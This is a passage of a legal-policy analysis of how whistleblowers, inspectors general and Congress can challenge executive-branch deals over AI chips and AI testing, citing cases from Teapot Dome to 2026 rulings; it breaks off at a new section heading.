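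Competitors can also be relators. Island Industries, an American maker of pipe fittings, accused its rival Sigma of misdescribing Chinese fittings to avoid duties. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld a judgment of about $26 million against Sigma. It also held that Island could sue in a district court, although the trade court has exclusive jurisdiction when the government itself sues to recover customs duties. A chipmaker that lost sales to a cheating competitor could therefore bring a qui tam suit without proving those losses, but it would need evidence of what the competitor had told customs officers.

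The Justice Department would have good reason to join such a case. The Trump administration has created a task force on trade fraud, which by July 2026 had counted more than $1 billion in recoveries and alleged losses, including about $150 million from pending cases, according to ABC11's *Trump task force uncovers more than $1B in alleged trade fraud* (2026). In 2025 Evolutions Flooring and its owners agreed to pay $8.1 million over duties on Chinese wood flooring, and Ceratizit USA agreed to $54.4 million over duties on tungsten carbide products. The law firm Whistleblower Law Collaborative (2026) also announced a settlement with a smaller importer, Redi-Bag USA, over plastic carrier bags from China.

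The chip seller might argue in its defense that the duty is an unconstitutional tax on exports, so it owed nothing. The duty's legality would then reach a court in an odd way, with the whistleblower defending a charge they might well think illegal. The argument could reduce the damages, but it is risky for a company that lied. In *Bryson v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a union officer who had falsely denied links to the Communist Party in a statement that the law required. The Court did not decide whether the requirement was constitutional, because he could have challenged it without lying. A judge might likewise tell the chip seller that it should have paid the duty and sued for a refund.

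### A firm that lies to get an export licence

Suppose a chip seller tells the Commerce Department that its Chinese customer has no military ties, although its sales staff know otherwise. The department grants a licence, and the seller declares the chips' true value and pays the full duty. The lie about the customer may be the most dangerous of the three, but it is the hardest to pursue under the act.

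The seller has not asked the government for payment. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), prosecutors accused a Louisiana lawyer of hiding who really owned a business that wanted state licences for video poker machines. They charged him with mail fraud, which covers schemes to obtain "money or property". The Supreme Court unanimously held that an unissued licence was not the state's property. Louisiana took a share of the machines' revenue, but the Court thought the state's main interest was in regulating gambling, and prosecutors had not alleged that the state had lost money it was owed.

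*Cleveland* interpreted a different statute, so it does not settle the chip seller's case. But the False Claims Act also defines a claim as a request for "money or property", and a judge would probably hold that an export licence is not property either. The federal government's 25 percent duty does not help the relator much, because Louisiana's share of gambling revenue did not turn its licences into property in *Cleveland*.

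The relator would also struggle to identify a debt that the seller had avoided. The Commerce Department can't charge a fee for the application, and although it could fine the seller for lying, a possible fine is not yet a debt. In *United States ex rel. Kasowitz Benson Torres v. BASF* (2019), a law firm accused chemical companies of hiding safety information from the Environmental Protection Agency. The D.C. Circuit held that fines the agency had never imposed did not count as obligations under the act. The same reasoning would probably protect an AI developer that concealed a dangerous incident from federal officials but had no contract with them.

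The whistleblower might have a case if the lie also helped the seller win a federal contract or reduce its customs bill. Otherwise, the whistleblower can report the lie, and the Commerce Department can revoke the licence or refer the matter to prosecutors. But the whistleblower can't make officials act if they want the sales to continue.

### How the Justice Department can end a case

The Justice Department can dismiss a whistleblower's qui tam suit over the whistleblower's objection, even if it declined to join at first. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), a doctor accused a company of helping hospitals to overbill Medicare. The government stayed out of the case for years, then asked the court to dismiss it because of the cost of continuing. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that the government must join a suit before it can dismiss it, and that the whistleblower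 is entitled to a hearing. But it said judges should grant the government's request in "all but the most exceptional cases", even if the whistleblower has a credible argument that the suit is worth pursuing.

A recent decision shows that a relator can lose for policy reasons. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, a company that ran test sites for Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. Ventavia fired her on the day she reported her concerns to the Food and Drug Administration. She sued in January 2021, later alleging that Pfizer had used manipulated data to obtain authorisation for the vaccine. The government first declined to join the case, then stepped in to have it dismissed. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden federal agencies with demands for documents.

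The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 13 November 2026. In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.*, Judge Don Willett (2026) wrote that the act lets private citizens sue but that the claims "remain the Government's to control". The department could give similar reasons for dismissing a suit against an AI company, such as that the suit conflicted with a policy of rapid military adoption or would expose classified tests. A relator with evidence that officials had acted corruptly might persuade a judge to refuse the dismissal, but that would not be easy under *Polansky*.

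The department can also settle a case over the whistleblower's objection, but only if a judge finds the terms fair, adequate and reasonable. So officials who wanted to include a pending fraud claim in a wider deal with an AI company would need a judge to approve that part.

A whistleblower who distrusts the current administration could wait to sue until the next one. The time limit is usually six years from the violation and can be as long as ten. But waiting is risky because only the first whistleblower to sue can pursue a particular fraud, and a journalist might discover it in the meantime.

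### When the facts are already public

A court must dismiss a qui tam suit if substantially the same allegations have already appeared in the news, a federal report or a congressional hearing, among other places. An advocacy group that read about an AI company's false invoices in a newspaper therefore usually couldn't sue over them. There are two exceptions:

- The relator is an "original source". An engineer who voluntarily told the government about skipped safety tests before the newspaper published its story would qualify. So might one who came forward later with independent knowledge that added something important.
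- The government opposes dismissal. This lets the department rescue a case it likes, but it need not do the same for a suit that embarrasses the administration.

If the department joins a case that relies mainly on information others have made public, a successful relator's share is lower, at most 10 percent.

This bar makes sense as a way to stop people from copying a news story and claiming a reward. It also means that publicity, which helps Congress and state attorneys general investigate a deal, can prevent a private person from suing over it.

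### The constitutional challenge

Companies have also argued that qui tam suits violate the Constitution. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor in Florida, accused her employer and related companies of using false diagnosis codes to get more money from Medicare. In September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed the case. She held that a relator exercises so much government power that the Constitution requires the President to appoint them, as it does for senior officials.

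The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on 1 September 2026. In *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, Judge Elizabeth Branch (2026) reasoned that a relator does not hold a continuing government post because the job lasts for one case, nobody else can be hired to do it, and the relator is paid once, and only if the case succeeds.

The court sent two other arguments back to Mizelle. The companies say that only the President and people the President controls may enforce federal law, and that the President has too little control over relators. Supporters of the act answer that the government can take over or dismiss any case, and that Congress has authorised qui tam suits since the country's earliest years. The Trump administration has defended the act in court.

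The issue may still reach the Supreme Court. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* notes that Justices Clarence Thomas, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett have expressed doubts about qui tam suits, although the Court declined to hear a challenge in May 2026. Similar arguments are pending in two other appeals courts. One of those cases involves a $1.64 billion award, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026), but the judges have sent the case to mediation.

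For now, whistleblowers can sue under the False Claims Act throughout the country. The Justice Department's power to dismiss their cases is one of the best arguments that the act is constitutional, but it also makes the act less useful against a company the administration wants to protect. If the Supreme Court struck down qui tam suits, the department could still bring fraud cases itself, but a whistleblower would have to persuade it to do so.

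## What can inspectors general do?

Inspectors general, the officials who audit and investigate federal agencies from the inside, can examine an executive-branch AI deal even if no court will review it. They can read the agency's files, demand documents from the company and publish what they find. Anyone can request an investigation without showing that the deal injured them, but nobody can force one. Inspectors general can't cancel a deal or order an agency to enforce a law, and the President can remove them. Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025.

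### Powers under the 1978 act

Congress created most of these posts through the Inspector General Act of 1978. The President appoints the inspectors general of the large departments with the Senate's consent, and the heads of many smaller agencies appoint their own. The act gives them four main powers:

- Records. They may see the agency's own files, and the heads of most departments can't stop an audit. The Defense Secretary is an exception and may block one to protect national security, but must then give Congress the reasons.
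- Subpoenas. They can require a company to hand over documents and ask a court to enforce the demand. Most of them can't force people outside the government to testify.
- Reports. They report to Congress twice a year. If they find a serious problem in between, they can report it to the agency's head, who has seven days to pass the report on to Congress.
- Referrals. They must tell the Attorney General when they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed a federal crime. The Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute.

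The café's neighbour could phone the park agency's inspector general, who could read the permit file, subpoena the café's accounts and report that the agency had no power to sell late hours. The report would not stop the music unless it led the agency to change its mind or someone else to intervene.

An inspector general can be more useful than a judge against a lax deal. A court reviews whether a deal is lawful, but an inspector general can also examine whether it works and what the government got for its money. The main gap is that no inspector general covers the White House. The President signed the Joint Commitment, so an inspector general could examine only what one department had done to carry it out.

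### The payments to AIG's trading partners

The 2008 rescue of AIG also led to an audit of a deal that everyone involved had accepted. AIG had sold banks contracts that protected them against losses on mortgage-linked securities. As the securities fell in value, AIG had to give the banks more and more cash, and it soon drew about $61 billion of its $85 billion government credit line, according to House Oversight Committee staff. In November 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged to buy the securities if the banks would cancel the contracts. Including the cash AIG had already given them, the banks received the full face value of about $62 billion.

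The banks that were AIG's counterparties had no reason to sue, and taxpayers who thought the price too high had no standing. But Congress had created a special inspector general for the bank rescue (SIGTARP), Neil Barofsky, who published *Factors Affecting Efforts to Limit Payments to AIG Counterparties* on 17 November 2009. Barofsky found that the New York Fed had made only "limited efforts to negotiate concessions" before it paid the banks 100 cents on the dollar (O'Hara 2009, in *TARP Watchdog*). One bank, UBS, had been willing to accept 2 percent less if the others did too. Barofsky concluded that the rescue had "effectively transferred tens of billions of dollars of cash" from the government to the banks (quoted in Calculated Risk 2009, in *TARP Watchdog*).

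The Fed rejected the criticism, according to Central Banking's *Fed counters criticisms of AIG rescue*. Its officials had told the auditors that they could not credibly threaten to let AIG fail after rescuing it, and that using their powers as bank supervisors to get a discount would have been improper. The first point is fair, but it doesn't explain why the officials gave up so quickly when one bank was ready to bargain.

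Barofsky's main lesson for later rescues was about disclosure. The Fed had resisted naming the banks because it said this would harm AIG, but when AIG named them in March 2009, the harm did not follow. The House Oversight Committee took up the audit at a hearing in January 2010, where Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner, who had run the New York Fed during the rescue, had to defend the payments in public. The banks kept the money, and the Fed later reported a gain of about $6.6 billion on the securities, though it would have made more if it had paid less for them.

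### The audit of the livestock agreements

The EPA's inspector general examined the deal with livestock farms ten years after the D.C. Circuit declined to review it. The inspector general's report, *Eleven Years After Agreement, EPA Has Not Developed Reliable Emission Estimation Methods* (2017), describes how far the agency had fallen behind on the methods it had promised for estimating farm emissions.

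The EPA had expected to start publishing its methods in 2009 and to have farms fitted with any necessary controls by 2010. It had planned methods for 36 combinations of pollutant and source, such as ammonia from pig barns, but by May 2017 it had drafted eight and finished none. Its science advisers had warned in 2013 that the drafts should not be applied nationwide, partly because the $15 million study had measured too few farms. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, had raised a similar concern in 2008. Key staff then retired, and the agency moved others to different work and stopped paying for the analysis.

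During all this time, the farms remained protected from civil enforcement. The auditors couldn't say how many were breaking the law, because the methods meant to establish that were missing. But they cited tests from a 2003 case in which two large egg farms had emitted 550 and 700 tons of dust a year. The threshold for needing a permit was 250 tons.

The inspector general made five recommendations. The EPA should plan the work properly, decide which methods it could produce, set public deadlines for them, and keep the public informed. If it could not produce a method, it should tell the farms that their protection for those emissions would end, as the agreements already required. The EPA accepted all five and promised to act by dates between March and September 2018.

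Only the fourth recommendation, on ending the protection, would have directly changed the deal, and it depended on a decision by the EPA. The agency's enforcement office replied that it would have to act only if the air office concluded that a method was impossible. The protection continued as long as the air office kept trying. Nearly 14,000 farms still had the protection in April 2023, according to Investigate Midwest's *7 key moments in EPA's 18-year-long delay in measuring livestock air emissions* (2023).

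An agency can therefore agree with an audit and still leave the deal in place for years. But the audit gave opponents evidence they didn't have in 2007, when the delay could still look temporary. A similar audit of an AI testing deal could help a plaintiff argue that the agency had abandoned the law.

### The request to investigate the Emirati chip deal

In May 2025 Trump agreed to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) buy 500,000 advanced AI chips. The American seller and the foreign buyers both wanted the deal, so neither had a reason to challenge it. On 11 February 2026, fifteen House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general, Duane Townsend, to investigate. In their letter, they allege a conflict of interest involving Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2026).

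Tahnoon controls G42, an AI company that was to receive 100,000 of the chips. American intelligence officials had earlier worried about G42's ties to the Chinese company Huawei. Months before the approval, one of Tahnoon's firms agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. About $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family entities, and $31 million went to entities connected to Steve Witkoff, the President's special envoy. Two G42 executives joined World Liberty's five-member board. Tahnoon also leads MGX, one of the TikTok investors, which used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

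The Democrats asked Townsend eight questions. They wanted to know whether the investment had influenced the licences, whether the White House or the Commerce Department had made the decision, whether anyone had assessed the risk to national security, and whether officials had objected.

The White House has denied any conflict of interest, saying that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. This is a weak answer, because Trump still benefits when a family company receives money. But the order of events doesn't prove that the investment led the administration to approve the chip sales. The administration also had a policy reason to approve them, which was to keep the Gulf states using American technology instead of Chinese. Internal licensing records could help show whether the investment influenced the decision, and an inspector general is entitled to see them.

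An inspector general could do less about Trump himself. The main criminal law on conflicts of interest does not apply to the President, though it covers most other executive officials. Townsend also had no authority over the White House, so he could see what it had told the Commerce Department but not its private discussions.

Townsend does not appear to have announced an investigation into the alleged conflict. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *OAE FY 2026 Work Plan* lists a project on how the department oversees exports of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The plan covers the year that began in October 2025, so the project may be unrelated to the letter. An audit of export oversight could answer some of the Democrats' questions about procedure without examining who paid whom.

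Earlier, in September 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Elissa Slotkin asked the acting inspectors general of the State and Commerce departments to investigate the roles of Witkoff and David Sacks, then the President's AI adviser, The Hill reported. The State Department's inspector general acknowledged the request on 12 December in what looked like a standard letter and did not commit to anything, according to Middle East Eye.

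Meanwhile, on 10 July 2026, the Commerce Department announced looser export controls for the UAE and promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Sydney Kamlager-Dove, who organised the February letter, and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, then wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking for an explanation, according to Kamlager-Dove's office. Kamlager-Dove seems never to have relied on the inspector general. In her office's *Kamlager-Dove Pursues Investigation into Corrupt Trump, UAE AI Chip Deal* (2026), she called the February letter a "precursor" to an investigation she would open herself once Democrats had a majority.

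### Other reviews of AI policy

Commerce's inspector general has continued to audit related programmes. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2026) assessed how well the bureau enforces export controls on China, including whether it checks where goods end up after shipment. The bureau had 60 days to reply with a plan. In August the office announced an audit of CHIPS Act payments to chipmakers, which will examine whether recipients used the money lawfully (Scott, 2026, *Audit of NIST's Oversight of Semiconductor Incentives Program Disbursements*). Most of the money for the government's Intel shares came from that programme, so the auditors could look at the deal. But an audit of how Intel spent the money would not determine whether the department had the power to demand shares in return.

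Neither the inspectors general nor the GAO appears to have published a review of the payments on chip sales, CAISI's testing agreements or OpenAI's Pentagon contract. All three would suit an audit, because auditors with access to the files could establish how officials arrived at the 15 percent rate for the chip payments, whether companies fixed the flaws that CAISI found, and how the Pentagon interprets the word "intentionally" in its contract with OpenAI.

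However, the GAO has given a legal opinion on a promise not to enforce an AI rule. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licence requirements for advanced chips to most of the world. That May, days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. On 12 May 2026, the GAO concluded that the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. The Congressional Record (2026) reprints the opinion.

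The GAO reasoned that the announcement "effectively sets aside" the licensing and reporting duties in the original rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it also quoted the Commerce Department's claim that the change would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". Environmental groups lost a similar argument in the livestock case, but the facts were better for the challengers this time because the department had stopped enforcing the rule for all companies, not just those that signed an agreement.

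The opinion doesn't bind the department, and the Congressional Review Act largely keeps such disputes out of court. But under Senate practice, publishing this kind of GAO opinion in the Congressional Record starts the period in which senators can use a fast procedure to try to overturn the rule. Warren had this one printed there on 18 May. The GAO is better protected than an inspector general because only Congress can remove its head.

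### Independence after the 2025 dismissals

The President may remove an inspector general for almost any reason but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons" (Congressional Research Service, 2025). On 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without notifying Congress in advance, in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities".

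Eight of the inspectors general Trump fired sued, including Robert Storch, whose office would have audited the Pentagon's AI contracts. On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington found that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that Trump could give the required notice and dismiss them again a month later, and that losing 30 days of work was "not irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). She paused their remaining claims, including one for back pay, until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*.

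In that decision, issued on 29 June 2026, the Court held six to three that Congress could not limit the President's reasons for removing members of the Federal Trade Commission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The ruling does not settle the inspectors general's case, because the 1978 act requires notice and an explanation but doesn't restrict the reasons for removal. The Court's broad view of the President's power still helps the government, which can argue that even a 30-day delay is an unlawful restriction.

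The case resumed in July. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* shows that on 20 July Judge Reyes told both sides to prepare to ask for a final judgment without a trial, and to arrange a conference for the week of 24 August. She does not appear to have ruled on the remaining claims since then. If the inspectors general win, they will probably get money and a declaration that Trump acted illegally, but not their jobs back.

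Some of the replacements are close to the officials they oversee. Cheryl Mason, the new inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs, had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary, according to *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026). Katz and Alms also found that the inspectors general of cabinet departments issued 15 percent fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. The average office had lost 19 percent of its staff since the end of 2024, according to *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026). Smaller offices would produce fewer reports even under fully independent leaders, so the figures don't prove that anyone is avoiding sensitive subjects.

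There are more direct signs of pressure on inspectors general. By June 2026, Trump had fired nearly 20 of them and the administration had held back money from the council that coordinates their work, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025) reported that lawmakers from both parties feared Hegseth's changes at the Pentagon would discourage whistleblowers. *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs* (Lerner, 2026) describes inspectors general as caught between the administration's priorities and the independence the law requires of them.

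The Commerce Department's audits of export enforcement and chip subsidies suggest that ordinary oversight continues. An investigation into whether the President's family profited from a chip deal would be a much harder test of that oversight, and Townsend was only an acting official when the Democrats asked for one. In December 2026 CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported that Commerce investigators had sought help outside the department by taking stalled smuggling cases to the FBI.

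## What can Congress do?

Congress can investigate a deal without showing that it suffered an injury, and it can pass a law that cancels the deal or lets somebody challenge it. But an investigation leaves the deal in force, and a law needs the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so it is much harder for Congress to end a deal the President favours than to expose it.

### The Teapot Dome leases

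In 1922 the Interior Secretary, Albert Fall, leased two of the Navy's oil reserves to private companies. Harry Sinclair's company got Teapot Dome in Wyoming, and Edward Doheny's got Elk Hills in California. Both men expected to make at least $100 million, so neither had any reason to sue. *United States v. Albert B. Fall* (Kobrick 2020) recounts how Fall negotiated with Sinclair in secret, invited no other bids and locked the signed lease in his desk.

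Someone at the Interior Department leaked the news, and on 29 April 1922 the Senate voted 58–0 to investigate. President Warren Harding sent the Senate thousands of documents and a letter saying that Fall's policy had his "entire approval". The hearings began in October 1923 and went so badly at first that some newspapers called them a waste of time. Then a publisher from New Mexico testified that Fall, who had once been too poor to pay the taxes on his ranch, had since paid them all and made expensive repairs.

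Fall told the committee that a newspaper owner had lent him $100,000. Senator Thomas Walsh travelled to Florida to question the owner, who admitted that Fall had returned his cheques uncashed. On 24 January 1924 Doheny testified that the money was his and that his son had taken it to Fall's apartment in a small black bag.

Within two weeks both chambers had passed a joint resolution, which has the force of law once the President signs it. The resolution (U.S. Congress, 1924) declared that officials had granted the leases without authority and in circumstances "indicating fraud and corruption". It directed the President to sue to cancel the leases and to appoint special counsel, with the Senate's consent, to run the cases instead of the Attorney General. Calvin Coolidge, who had become President when Harding died, signed it on 8 February.

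The special counsel sued in March 1924, and the Supreme Court cancelled both sets of leases in 1927. *Pan American Petroleum and Transport Company et al. v. United States* (1927) gave two independent reasons for cancelling Doheny's: he had corruptly obtained Fall's influence, and the law did not authorise the deal. Congress had let the Navy Secretary "exchange" oil from the reserves, and the companies argued that this covered swapping crude oil for fuel tanks at Pearl Harbor. The Court rejected this argument because in 1913 Congress had withdrawn the Navy's general power to build fuel depots, and it had never approved the ones at Pearl Harbor.

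In *Mammoth Oil v. United States*, the case about Sinclair's lease, the U.S. Supreme Court found that officials had paid for construction with oil to evade a rule that money from oil sales must go to the Treasury. Someone challenging the Intel stake could similarly argue that officials used grant money to buy something Congress had not agreed to buy.

*Pan American* would help a government that wanted to undo an AI deal. In that case, the government did not have to prove that it had lost money on the leases. One of Doheny's companies had spent about $9.3 million on tanks and fuel oil for the Navy, and the Court refused to credit the company for any of it. The Court also allowed Doheny's Senate testimony as evidence against his companies, so the Senate hearings helped the government win the lawsuit.

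Congress could not have cancelled the leases without the executive's help:

| Step | Who took it | Did it need the executive? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry, April 1922 | Senate | No |
| Supplying the lease records, 1922 | Harding | Yes |
| Questioning Fall and the oilmen, 1923–24 | Senate committee | No |
| Directing suits by law, February 1924 | Both chambers and Coolidge | Yes |
| Appointing special counsel, February 1924 | Coolidge and the Senate | Yes |
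| Suing to cancel the leases, March 1924 | Special counsel | Yes |
| Prosecuting Sinclair for refusing to answer questions, 1927 | Prosecutors | Yes |

Coolidge had good reasons to cooperate. He had not been President when Fall granted the leases, there was evidence of bribery, and the Senate had passed the resolution 89–0. Trump announced the chip payments himself and signed the Joint Commitment, so he is unlikely to hire lawyers to challenge either. Congress can't appoint its own lawyers to bring such a case for the government, because the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that officials chosen by Congress may not enforce federal law in court. The Coolidge precedent would be more useful to a new President in 2029.

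### Subpoenas and how long they take

A second Senate committee investigated why Harding's Attorney General, Harry Daugherty, had failed to prosecute people involved in the scandals. Daugherty's brother, who ran a bank in Ohio, ignored two subpoenas, so the Senate sent an officer to arrest him. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the arrest and called the power to demand information "an essential and appropriate auxiliary to the legislative function". The Court also said that neither chamber may investigate private affairs without a legislative purpose. An inquiry into an AI deal would easily pass that test, because Congress could legislate on export fees, government shareholdings or model testing.

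The party in control of a chamber largely decides whom it subpoenas. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), the chairs of most House committees can issue a subpoena on their own. In the Senate, only the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee can do so without the consent of the senior minority member. Other Senate chairs who can't get that consent generally need a committee vote.

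Most witnesses cooperate without a subpoena. If a witness defies one, a chamber can vote to hold the witness in criminal contempt, which carries up to a year in prison. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. In 2012 the House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt over records of a failed operation against gun smugglers, and the department, which he led, declined to charge him. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) considers criminal contempt largely ineffective when the administration is on the witness's side. The administration will often side with a company that has just made a deal with it. An executive who refused to cooperate would still risk prosecution later, because the government usually has five years to bring charges and a new administration takes office in January 2029.

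A chamber can also sue for a court order to comply with a subpoena. Co-Equal's *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* notes that this is rare, partly because it takes so long. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019. The full D.C. Circuit confirmed that the committee had standing to sue, but McGahn didn't testify until June 2021, after a new administration had agreed to it.

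Congress can compel private companies more easily than government officials. A federal statute lets the Senate sue private witnesses who defy subpoenas, but generally not officials who refuse in their official capacity. In March 2016 the Senate voted 96–0 to sue Carl Ferrer, chief executive of the classified advertising site Backpage, who had defied a subpoena for documents about how the site screened advertisements for sex trafficking. Less than five months later, a judge ordered Ferrer to comply.

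Officials can also cite executive privilege, which protects the President's confidential communications. A company has no such privilege, though the White House might claim it over the company's conversations with officials. That claim would be weaker than one over advice that officials gave one another. Teter's testimony about Nvidia's chip sales shows that a committee can learn a lot about a deal from the company.

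A committee would have a harder time getting the President's personal records, for example to find out whether the President profited from a deal. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena was broader than necessary, how strong the evidence of a legislative purpose was, and how much the demand would burden the President. That dispute began in 2019, and the D.C. Circuit was still ruling on it in 2022. The Congressional Research Service thinks this stricter test probably doesn't apply to ordinary investigations of agencies, so a request for the Commerce Department's licensing files should be easier to enforce.

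### Withholding money

Congress can forbid an agency to spend money on something, usually by adding a clause called a rider to an annual spending bill. A rider could, for instance, bar the Commerce Department from using its budget to process an export licence if the exporter has to pay the government a share of its sales.

People with a direct stake can sometimes enforce a rider in court. Since 2014 Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. Prosecutors kept bringing marijuana cases, and in *United States v. McIntosh* (2016) the Ninth Circuit held that defendants who had fully complied with state law could have their prosecutions stopped. An exporter or a competitor might be able to enforce a rider on chip licences in the same way.

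A rider is less useful against a deal that costs almost nothing. Congress could stop agencies from paying staff to work on the Joint Commitment, but the companies' promises would remain. The President can also veto a spending bill, although a veto may shut down parts of the government. This risk often gives a rider a better chance than a separate bill on the same subject, but the other party can use the threat of a shutdown too.

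The Senate can also refuse to confirm the President's nominees until it gets documents or a change in policy. It doesn't need the House or the President to do this, but the President can often fill the jobs with acting officials.

### Cancelling a deal by law

Congress once wrote laws that let one or both chambers overturn an executive decision without the President's approval. The Supreme Court ruled against that practice in *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha* (1983). The House had used such a law to cancel the Attorney General's decision to let Jagdish Chadha, a student whose visa had expired, stay in the country. The Court held that a measure with legal effect must pass both chambers and go to the President, who may veto it.

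A President who makes an unpopular deal needs the support of only 34 of the 100 senators to keep Congress from cancelling it by law, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In February 2019, for example, Trump declared a national emergency to get border wall money that Congress had refused him. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248–181 to override the veto, well short of two-thirds.

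Congress can avoid this problem by passing a law in advance under which a deal expires unless both chambers approve it. By statute, the temporary tariffs that 24 states challenged in 2026 expire after 150 days unless Congress extends them. If Congress applied the same rule to payments for export licences, the President would need votes in Congress to keep a deal. But a President would have to sign that law first, or Congress would have to override a veto.

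### Can members of Congress sue?

Individual members of Congress usually lack standing to challenge a deal, even if it takes a power that belongs to Congress. The main case is *Raines v. Byrd* (1997). Congress had just passed the Line Item Veto Act, which let the President sign a spending bill and then cancel parts of it. Six members who had voted against the act sued under a provision that allowed "any Member of Congress" to bring a case.

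In *Raines*, the Supreme Court ruled seven to two against the members of Congress who had sued. They had lost some political power, but so had every other member equally, and neither chamber had authorised the suit. They could also still persuade their colleagues to repeal the act. The Court distinguished *Coleman v. Miller* (1939), in which it had let Kansas state senators sue because their votes would have defeated a constitutional amendment if the lieutenant governor had not cast a disputed tie-breaking vote. A senator who says that the chip payments take over Congress's taxing power has a complaint much more like the one in *Raines*.

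President Bill Clinton soon used the line item veto to cancel a provision that protected New York from repaying money to the federal government, and another that gave a tax benefit to sellers of food processing plants. New York City and a potato growers' cooperative sued, and in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998) the Supreme Court struck down the Line Item Veto Act. A member of Congress who opposes an AI deal may therefore achieve more by finding a business or state that has lost money and filing a brief supporting its case.

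Members may have a better claim when a statute entitles them personally to information. A 1928 law requires agencies to answer requests from any seven members of what is now the House Oversight Committee. Democrats on the committee used it to seek records about the government's lease of a Washington building to Trump's company for a hotel. The D.C. Circuit let the case proceed in 2020. The Supreme Court agreed in 2023 to review that decision, but the members dropped the suit and the Court vacated the ruling, so it is still an open question whether members can sue under the law.

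### Can a whole chamber sue?

A chamber has a stronger claim than a single member, especially over spending. After the House failed to override Trump's veto over the border wall, it sued to stop his administration from moving money to the project. In September 2020 a D.C. Circuit panel unanimously let the House pursue its claim that the transfers violated the Constitution's rule that only Congress can authorise spending. The Fiscal Times quoted Judge David Sentelle's opinion that the rule requires "two keys to unlock the Treasury", one of which belongs to the House. The panel did not let the House bring a separate claim under the Administrative Procedure Act.

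The ruling is no longer binding, because the Supreme Court vacated it in 2021 after the Biden administration stopped building the wall. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Why the D.C. Circuit Likely Was Incorrect* also argues that the ruling conflicted with *Virginia House of Delegates v. Bethune-Hill* (2019). In that case, a court threw out voting districts for Virginia's lower chamber because of racial gerrymandering. The state's attorney general accepted the decision, and the Supreme Court held that the lower chamber could not appeal alone, partly because it was only one chamber of the legislature.

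The two chambers would avoid that objection by suing together. In *Arizona State Legislature v. Arizona Independent Redistricting Commission* (2015), the Supreme Court let a whole state legislature sue over the loss of its power to draw voting districts. But the Court said it was not deciding whether Congress could sue the President.

Even with both chambers involved, only some AI deals would make a plausible case. The Intel purchase is probably the best candidate, because the government spent money that Congress had approved for another purpose. The government would answer that the statute permitted the purchase. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Participation in Litigation*, a chamber generally can't sue just because officials are misreading a statute, so the chambers would have to argue that the government spent money without permission. The chip payments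 bring in money instead of spending it, and no court has clearly held that a chamber may sue to protect its taxing power. The Joint Commitment doesn't take money or a vote away from Congress.

Judges are wary of suits by a chamber of Congress because they do not want to settle every dispute between the President and Congress. That concern is valid, since without limits a chamber could turn any political defeat into a lawsuit. Judges also point out that Congress can defend itself by cutting budgets or passing laws, but this argument is weak when the President can veto the law that would stop the conduct. Limiting chambers to cases about unapproved spending seems a reasonable compromise, because judges can compare what officials spent with what Congress authorised.

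### Letting outsiders sue

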